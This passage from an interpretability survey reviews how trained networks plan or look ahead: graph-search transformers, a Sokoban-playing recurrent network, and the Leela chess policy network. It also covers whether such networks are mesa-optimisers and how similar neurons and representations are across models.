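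They tested this explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another, where the two outputs should mean the same thing if the explanation is right. The head in layer 3 should output the node two steps above the goal, so swapping in its output from a different tree with the same node in that place should change nothing. Swaps like this preserved nearly all of the model's performance on paths of up to five steps.

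For longer paths, the model also starts climbing from other nodes in parallel. It stores the resulting path fragments at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and the last position then picks up a fragment that overlaps with its own. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored fragments with those from another tree, performance was unaffected on paths of up to four steps but dropped sharply on paths of more than five. As a fallback heuristic, the model raises the scores of the current node's children unless they are at the tip of a branch, which is a sensible guess when the goal is far away.

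Climbing from the goal is look-ahead along a single line rather than search, because there is only one way up and so no alternatives to compare. But the procedure takes its goal as an input and works for any goal in any tree of this size. A network can therefore accept new goals without comparing candidates, whereas general-purpose search requires doing both. The analysis covers only prompts that list the connections from the tips up to the root, although preliminary checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

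*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task in one-layer transformers that write out their intermediate steps. They can write the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it, but they have to detect when they have reached the root and should switch to reversing it.

### Merging paths in larger graphs

On most maps, several roads lead to each place, so working backwards from the goal also involves choices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal, using graphs with one-way connections and no loops.

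What the model learned depended heavily on the training data. Randomly generated graphs usually require looking only one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly when the task needed five, even though it had seen some such examples. A six-layer model did almost perfectly on every kind of graph tested after training on a balanced set, in which every lookahead depth was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A model trained on depths up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

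To find the algorithm, the team changed attention weights one at a time to see which mattered, then altered the input to see what information each of those depended on. They found that the position for each node stores a set of nodes reachable from it. If node 1's set contains node 3, and node 3's set contains node 5, the next layer can merge the sets, adding node 5 to node 1's. The model does this for every node in parallel, and the distance covered can double with each layer. This algorithm accounted for nearly all the examples they checked in the trained models, and their method did not find it in an untrained one.

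Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models with 14 random seeds for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, models with more parameters did not consistently need less training. Models needed fewer layers when they could write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up, but larger graphs were still harder to learn.

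The team concluded that standard training will not teach transformers to search robustly, however large they are. The experiments don't support such a broad claim, because the models were tiny and were trained only on graphs. The team also suggested that training on easy problems first might help. As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the main obstacle seems to be finding the algorithm during training, since the architecture can clearly run it.

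### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a warehouse worker pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The worker can't pull boxes, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area.

The most studied network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the board. Small filters called kernels calculate each square's new value from the three-by-three patch around it. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move. It has about 1.29 million parameters.

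The training was model-free, meaning the developers gave the network neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. It learned only from rewards, earning 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and losing 1 for pushing one off and 0.1 for every step.

The network plays better if it has more time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made it process the opening position several times before moving. Six of these "thinking steps" increased the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points. On the levels it solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

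The network also delays on its own. Near the start of a level, the worker often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers the score. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. This suggests most of the circles serve to gain time, but the behaviour alone doesn't show what the network does with that time.

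### Reading the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC they had trained. For every square, they used linear probes to predict the direction, if any, from which the worker would next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the worker would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. The probes did far better than ones that read the raw board, so the network must have computed something about its future moves.

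When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. At the start of a level, several routes grew at once, some forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network began with a direct route that was blocked by a wall, then replaced it with a longer one. The predictions became more accurate during thinking steps.

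To test whether the network uses these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the network's memory, marking the short route as "never" and pointing the worker towards the long one. The worker took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random directions. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

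Those levels were simple and handmade, but Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box movements predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Using the probe to change a push to a particular direction worked 49.3% of the time, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked 82.5% of the time. The equivalent figures for the worker's own movements were only 7.1% and 20.7%. If the team forced a bad plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, which a fixed list of moves could not do.

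### How the weights build a plan

A later paper by part of the same team, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explains how the network builds its plan. The team found that individual channels represent the routes, so probes were unnecessary. They call 59 of the 96 channels "path channels", of which 20 represent box movements, 10 represent the worker's movements, and 29 combine several directions. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box on that square to the right.

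The network builds a route from these parts:

1. **Starting points.** Kernels that read the board activate path channels on or next to the boxes, the targets and the worker.
2. **Extension.** Other kernels copy this activation one square further along, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass it to a channel for another direction, which lets the route turn. Because they are weaker, the network prefers to continue straight ahead.
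3. **Stopping.** Obstacles and targets add negative values that keep the route from running through walls or past its destination.
4. **Backtracking.** The extension kernels copy negative values too. If a route hits a wall, they carry the negative value back along it and erase it, which allows another route to grow.
5. **Selection.** Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the direction with the highest activation wins.

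For example, in a corridor of six squares with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, the worker must push the box right when it is on squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. The "box right" channel is first active at square 2, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target. One extension from each end adds squares 3 and 4, which completes the route. Extending only from the box would take three rounds. If square 4 were a wall, a negative value there would spread back to squares 3 and 2 and cancel the route.

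The worker's channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the worker has to stand behind the box to push it. They also add a route for the worker to reach that position. Other channels pick out the next move.

Two boxes sometimes need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network has separate channels for moves within about 10 steps and for later moves. Only the short-term channels take part in the selection, so the plan for a later move can remain until the earlier move is over.

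### Testing the weight-level account

The team tested the backtracking mechanism on a level where the network first explores a dead end. When they changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the network tried to take the box through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, at moments when a route would normally fade next to a negative value. The change kept the route active 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as selection. As expected, when they removed the kernels through which two directions suppress each other, two rival routes stayed active together.

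To see how much the network depends on path channels, the team erased the information these channels carried over from the previous step. The channels could still recompute whatever was obvious from the current board. The erasure reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, whereas doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing this information from 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't mainly due to the number of channels.

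They also edited channels to make the worker take a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels and 53.2% for the worker's channels. It worked at least 98.9% of the time for the channels that pick out the next move, but that is weak evidence about planning because those channels are close to the output. The box channels' score is only a little better than the earlier probes' 82.5%. The main advance over the probes is that the new account explains how routes grow and disappear.

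The account also helped the team fix a failure. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, including the outer walls. On much larger boards, activation faded after 10 to 15 squares, so long routes never connected. When the team multiplied the kernels that maintain and update the memory by 1.2, the network solved a 40×40 level that it had previously failed to solve. (The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.) For boards this large, the team also had to replace the network's final layers with a probe, because those layers only accept 10×10 boards.

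The explanation is incomplete. The team could not find a clear meaning for 21 channels. They also don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the worker one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims to settle whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. It makes a good case that the Sokoban network plans, because the network builds alternative routes, has a partial model of which moves are possible, abandons routes that fail, and selects one to follow.

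The objective that the definition requires is harder to find. The team suggests that the activations in the path channels act as a learned value function, an estimate of how good each move is. Targets add positive values, obstacles add negative ones, and the network takes the strongest route. But the network loses 0.1 points for every step in training, so an accurate value function would give a longer route a lower value, which the path channels don't do.

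The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first and then suppresses the alternatives. To separate a route's length from how soon it connects, researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, but each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

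The preference for short routes therefore comes from how the process unfolds. The network doesn't calculate a score for each route and compare them. Water poured into a maze also tends to reach the exit by the shortest route first, though nothing in the water represents length. A separate output of the network estimates future reward. The training procedure uses this estimate to improve the network, but the network doesn't use it when choosing a move.

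In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, in the sense of choosing between plans by their predicted value. They could not find a value for each plan with a probe, and the thinking time a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions A\* would explore. The later work answers part of this objection by showing two complete routes active at once and a mechanism that chooses between them, but it doesn't identify a score separate from the routes.

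Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser then depends on whether the strength of a route's activation counts as an explicitly represented objective. Counting it as one seems generous, since the same activations also store the plan, and their strength partly reflects which route arrived first. The network is good evidence that training can produce a planner nobody designed, but weaker evidence that such a planner can have its own explicit goal. Its departure from the training reward is also harmless. The team had to edit the network's memory to make it choose a longer route, and its plan was still to get the boxes onto the targets.

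### Giving a small agent a new goal

The Sokoban network reads the positions of the targets from the board, so it can plan for targets in new places. Bush and colleagues also found that it formed plans on levels with extra boxes and targets. But every level defines success in the same way. When researchers forced the worker to take a longer route, they changed the plan but not the goal. Activating the target signal on an empty square might make the network push a box there, but that would only move a target. *Searching for Goals* describes retargeting as infeasible in this game, so we can't learn much from this network about Wentworth's proposal to retarget a general search.

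*Searching for Goals* looks for a better test in Craftax, the Minecraft-like game discussed earlier, where transplanting a small share of an agent's weights changed which goal it pursued. Adding the directions found by the researchers' probes to the agent's activations did not change its goal. The transplants worked only for goals that are useful in the normal game, such as gathering coal, killing cows or building bridges. The researchers could not see how to give the agent an arbitrary goal this way, though they suggest that agents built on language models may have learned about enough goals for this not to matter.

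They also describe a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues, in which a maze-solving agent represented a feature only imperfectly related to its intended goal. Changing this representation changed where the agent went. Some small agents may therefore have internal goals that researchers can edit, but changing which location an agent represents is much more limited than retargeting a general search. The Craftax agent could take on several goals but showed no sign of long-range planning, while the Sokoban network plans far ahead for a single kind of goal. A proper test of Wentworth's proposal would need an agent that can take on several goals and plan far ahead for each.

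### What recurs across networks

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* looks for the same mechanism in four more DRCs trained from different random seeds. An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 worker channels in each. All four had similar extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of suppression between directions. These similarities are in the weights, so they are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar behaviour would be. However, the paper does not report repeating the ablations on these networks, and the automatic method is imperfect.

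These networks differ only in their random seed. Their design also makes this solution natural, since the memory is shaped like the board and each kernel passes information to neighbouring squares. Results from one architecture on one game can show that training reliably produces a planning mechanism under those conditions, but not that other networks would learn the same one.

In first steps beyond this, Bush and colleagues found the same plan representations in a DRC with one layer that runs nine times per move, in another with nine layers that run once, and in a ResNet, which has no recurrence. In the ResNet, the probes for box movements improved until about layer 10, and those for the worker's movements until about layer 16. It seems to plan the boxes' routes first and then the worker's movements. But the evidence that the ResNet extends routes from both ends comes from a few examples,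 and all of these networks also use a grid-shaped memory and local kernels.

Changing the game made more difference. In a small version of Pac-Man, a DRC showed little sign of representing its movements for the rest of the game, but probes could decode some information about its next 16 moves. The network often seemed to plan a path to a nearby item and to consider several paths at once. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary and suspect that their probes only approximate what the network represents.

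A network can also find good routes without any evidence that it searches. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, trained a transformer to find short round trips through 100 cities, and its tours were close to the best possible. It builds a tour by repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring city. Narad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features for cities on the outer boundary, for dense clusters, and for lines that divide the map. Similar types of feature appeared across several training runs, but this evidence of recurrence is tentative because they identified the features by eye. They also did not test whether the features affect the tour. Such features could support either good heuristics or a search, so the study provides no evidence that an optimiser recurs across runs.

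The path-finding transformers and the Sokoban network all build pieces of a route in parallel and join them. This is a good strategy for them because each can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps. But attention can connect distant positions directly, so the graph transformer can double the distance it covers with each layer, while the Sokoban network extends a route by one square at a time. Going from a route of 16 steps to one of 32 could take the transformer a single extra layer, while the Sokoban network, working from both ends, would need about eight more rounds of extension. We could not predict that difference from a description general enough to cover both algorithms.

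## Look-ahead in a strong chess network

Researchers trained most of the networks in the previous sections to study them. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine trained to win games, and it is the strongest engine built around a neural network. Finding look-ahead inside Leela would show that such a mechanism can arise in a network nobody designed as a test case.

At full strength, Leela combines a neural network with a search program that explores possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues left out the search program and studied only the policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in a single pass. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

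The policy network learned to predict which moves an earlier version of Leela had favoured after searching. Training it to reproduce search results in a single forward pass made it more likely to develop internal look-ahead. The Sokoban network, by contrast, learned to plan from rewards alone.

Leela's policy network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Each of its 64 tokens represents a square of the board, and attention can move information between any two squares. The output layer scores a move using only the vectors for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the vectors for the squares involved.

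### Positions that need look-ahead

Simple heuristics are enough to choose a good move in many chess positions, so Jenner and colleagues had to find positions where those heuristics fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They discarded those that a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters could solve. They also discarded those that Leela got wrong, because they had no reason to expect Leela to represent the correct line of play internally. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

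In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only legal reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. Without the rook move, White would have given away a knight and gained nothing.

Activation patching also needs a second version of each position. The team made small random changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and kept a change only if it made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network. This excluded obvious changes, such as a new pawn that attacks the square where the knight lands, and left changes whose importance is hard to detect without looking ahead.

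### Future moves inside the network

The team replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the winning move, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the total probability of all other moves. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

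They expected the first move's landing square and the altered square to matter, because the output depends directly on the landing square and the two positions differ at the altered square. Of the remaining squares, even the most important one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

The altered square mattered most in early layers, the third move's landing square in middle layers, and the first move's landing square in the final layers. This suggests that information about the rook move travels from h4 to g6, where the network uses it to score the knight move. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information along this route. The head has a single weight connecting the two squares, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.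 Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. When the team blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue past the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what a piece could do after a future move.

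The probe described earlier predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, which is further evidence that the network represents future moves. The puzzles all had one clear line of play, so this result is only weak evidence of how accurate the probe would be in ordinary positions.

These results are good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, but they don't show how it finds those moves. It might, for example, recognise a familiar checkmating pattern around h4. The effects were also generally much weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the reply lands on the same square, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection.

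Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they studied unusually complex positions and that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. The most important limitation is that they tested only a single line of play. A network could follow one promising line and fall back on a generally safe move if that line fails, without comparing two plans.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a clear effect in many types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than one on a network with random weights. Seven moves, four of them the player's, therefore seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

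The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves in some puzzles. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. This held whether the pattern began on the first move or a later one, with exceptions in a few types of puzzle. Because attention processes all squares at once, one head can handle several future moves, and the network doesn't need a separate copy for each. A different head in the same layer was more active in lines that don't end in checkmate.

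To study alternatives, Cruz searched about four million puzzles and found 609 in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, with a clear continuation after both. Each of these puzzles therefore has two lines, A and B. Patching the landing square of B's first move made the network more likely to choose A. This was expected, because the probabilities add up to one, so lowering B's score raises A's probability. The more informative result was that patching the landing square of B's *third* move often had the same effect.

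The network therefore represents later moves in more than one line, and these moves influence its choice. This comes closer to search. Any policy network scores all its moves and favours the highest-scoring one, but in Cruz's results the score of a first move also depends on the moves that could follow it.

The head in layer 12 seemed to process the two lines independently, so the network may run two separate look-aheads, each adding to the score of its own first move. The case for search would be stronger if the network evaluated the end of each line by a common standard, or if finding a flaw in one line made it explore another. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group Cruz reported. Cruz says the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

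Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found similar separation in a newer Leela network. They approximated its attention and MLP layers with sparse models, then identified the 100 features that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the features in either set. The network may therefore process its candidate moves largely in parallel, although its output layer encourages this by reading the scores of most moves from different squares. They also found look-ahead in one case study, which is early evidence that the mechanism recurs within the Leela family.

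### Correct moves that disappear

Look-ahead can find a winning move that the network then fails to play. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the network that Jenner and colleagues studied would play if it stopped at a given layer. For each layer, they switched off the later layers' contributions and applied the network's own output layer to the result.

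The top-ranked move often changed between layers. In one puzzle, captures ranked highest in the early layers, a queen check that loses the queen ranked highest at layer 9, and a rook move ranked highest at layer 12. The final output gave the correct move, a knight sacrifice, a probability of 87.5%. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the ranking of moves in the middle layers had little in common with the final ranking. This looks more like a succession of different answers than the gradual correction of one.

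In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They included only puzzles in which the network could find the player's remaining moves after the correct first move. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and 46% ended in checkmate. In 68%, the network instead chose a quiet move, which makes no immediate capture or threat.

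The correct move might have come top in these puzzles for some reason other than look-ahead. For example, a layer that favours captures will sometimes choose the right sacrifice by luck. To check this, the team repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that the network solved. The team took an unusually large effect from patching the later landing squares as a sign of look-ahead, and found it in 86% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test this way.

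The network could look ahead without that being why it ranked the correct move first. The team therefore took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they removed the key attention weight in layer 12, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they instead removed the head's other 4,095 weights. Removing both the key weight and the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head raised the figure to 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds on how often the correct move's rank depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes, but simpler cues may have produced the correct move in many of the remaining puzzles.

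### A preference for safe play

To find out what displaced the correct moves, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish to calculate how the moves favoured at each layer would change properties such as king safety and threats. The moves favoured at early and middle layers tended to attack the opponent, while those favoured at late layers increasingly protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

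They then changed the activations in layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, a technique called steering. They had calculated the direction of the change from ordinary games, not from puzzles. With steering, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions was much less effective.

The 71.7% figure probably overstates how often steering restored a solution that look-ahead had found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. But it also solved about a third of the puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer, which had no visible solution to restore. Steering probably makes the network generally more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices.

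Steering at layer 2 gives more direct evidence that late layers displace the correct move. In the forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its value without steering through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer, as expected if steering weakens a late preference for safety rather than helping the network find a better solution earlier.

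Sandmann and colleagues describe the correct moves as overridden, which may overstate the usual change. In the forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the correct move fell from 26% just before the last layer to 16% in the output, so the network often had a promising candidate rather than a settled answer.

The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault. The search that produces Leela's training targets favoured the correct move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so training would have rewarded the right answer if these positions had come up. The final layer is also useful overall, since without it the network would miss about 23% of the puzzles it normally solves. A preference for safety can improve play in most positions and still cause errors in unusual ones. The full engine corrects nearly all of these errors, finding the first move in 97.8% of the forgotten puzzles when it can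 search up to 800 positions.

Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but they ran their causal tests on only one. Lin and colleagues describe a similar error in the newer network, which gave a move that delivers immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8%. This rose to 90.6% when they suppressed a feature that detects one of the player's own pawns, even though that pawn plays no part in the checkmate. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defence, but this is a single example.

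### Predicting behaviour from an algorithm

In the Sokoban network, editing the planned route of a box usually changed how the network moved it. In Leela, look-ahead is only one influence on a move's score. Researchers could describe the look-ahead perfectly and still predict the wrong move if they didn't know how strongly the late layers favour safety in that position. A missed checkmate in two doesn't show that Leela can't look that far ahead, because the relevant information is there and steering can often bring out the correct move.

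The location of a computation can also depend on the input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights increased the average depth of the attention heads that influence knight forks (attacks on two pieces at once) by 0.88 layers. The shift was no greater for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one, so it doesn't seem to reflect longer look-ahead. Still, it means that a circuit diagram made at one rating may be inaccurate at another.

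The forgotten puzzles also provide some evidence about search. Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move. A search that compared the two estimates would have chosen correctly in those cases. The policy network doesn't seem to make this comparison effectively in a single pass, at least in these puzzles.

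This makes Leela a poor candidate for Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search. None of these studies identified a separate internal goal that researchers could replace. Even if they could redirect the look-ahead, the late layers would still favour moves that are safe in ordinary chess and might suppress the moves the new goal required.

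## Comparing neurons, features and representations across models

Working out how a network plays chess or Sokoban takes a lot of effort, so researchers rarely repeat the analysis on many networks. An easier way to look for universality is to run two networks on the same inputs and measure how similar their activations are. Researchers can do this for thousands of neurons at once without understanding any of them. But a match only shows that the networks hold similar information, and they may still use it differently.

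### Matching neurons

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski et al., 2015) compared four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. It matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most closely across many images. Some neurons had almost perfect counterparts, while others had none. Groups of neurons were more consistent across networks than individual neurons. For example, one network might use six neurons to represent the same variation in faces that another represents with five, which leaves at least one neuron without a counterpart of its own.

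Results in language models are similar. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and, for each neuron, found the most correlated neuron in each of the other models. With so many candidates, some neurons will match fairly well by chance, so they also found the best match among random mixtures of the other model's neurons. A neuron's "excess correlation" is the first correlation minus the second, averaged over the other four models.

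Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the random mixtures, has an excess correlation of 0.6 and passes. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed, and 4.2% of those in GPT-2 small. These shares are low for models with the same design and training data, which they chose as the most favourable conditions for finding universal neurons.

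The universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Many respond to a particular word, and the team found neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as plurals, or a topic such as medicine.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the weights to work out how neurons affect the output. Some neurons raise the probability of a group of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others lower the probability of such a group. One neuron in the last layer hardly changes the ranking of the possible next tokens but makes the model less confident. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote tokens become more common after about the middle layer, and neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them at the very end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. This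 pattern recurs across models much more widely than individual neurons do. It resembles iterative refinement but isn't evidence that the models perform a search.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal was 4.7% a quarter of the way through and 5.7% at the three-quarter mark. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The study had no earlier checkpoints, so it doesn't show when most of these neurons first appeared. The exact percentages also depend heavily on an arbitrary threshold for counting a neuron as universal. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubled the final share to 11.3%.

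Ablating the universal neurons, especially those in the first layer, substantially changed the models' predictions. Nandan and colleagues report that ablating all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean that about 95% of the MLP neurons hardly matter. That is difficult to believe, and they don't make clear how many neurons were in the control group, so the comparison is weak evidence that universal neurons are especially important.

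### Matching features

Individual neurons may be the wrong thing to compare, because two networks could spread the same features across their neurons differently. Sparse autoencoders should help. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Lan and colleagues, uses them to compare language models, and Nandan and colleagues describe the result as significant alignment between the models' features. The claim is about the feature spaces as a whole, so many individual features could still have no exact match in the other model.

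This method has its own source of error because it compares two autoencoders as well as two models. Autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn partly different features from the same data, and Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's failure modes. For example, one autoencoder might learn a single feature for dogs, while another learns separate features for large and small dogs. If a feature in one model has no match in another, the models may differ, or the autoencoders may have divided up the same information differently.

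A sensible control is to train two autoencoders on the same model and count how many of their features match. If only 60% did, a 60% match between two models would be no evidence that the models differ.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Another approach is to compare which inputs each network treats as similar, without matching individual neurons or features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to argue for a bold version of strong universality, in which networks with different objectives and training data, even text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is only a shadow of an ideal reality.

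Their measure needs a set of matched inputs, such as photographs with captions. For each photograph, researchers find the *k* other photographs whose vectors are closest to it in the image model. They then find the *k* captions that are closest to its caption in the language model. The score for item *i* is the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common:

*sᵢ* = |*N*ᵢᵐᵃᵍᵉ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵗᵉˣᵗ(*i*)| / *k*

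Suppose *k* is 3 and the item is a red car. If the image model's nearest neighbours are items 4, 9 and 12, and the language model's are 4, 12 and 30, the two lists share two out of three items, so the score for this item is 0.67. The overall score is the average over all items. Rotating either model's vectors doesn't affect the score, because the same items stay close together.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with image models. But the agreement reached only 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours on average, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

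They expect convergence partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They also think that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation and that training favours simple ones. For an idealised world, they show that networks trained to recognise which observations occur close together would learn vectors *f* that satisfy:

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant

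The fraction is how often *a* and *b* occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. If red and orange occur together twice as often as chance predicts, the fraction equals 2, whether the network sees the colours or reads their names. The argument assumes that every observation captures all the information about the underlying event, but real images and text don't. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

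### How much of the convergence is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity increase with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs overall. It gives a positive score even to unrelated random vectors, and the score grows as the vectors gain dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often report only the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could score highly by luck. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

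To correct for both problems, the team shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the photographs, and repeated the comparison many times. They set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. If that score is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

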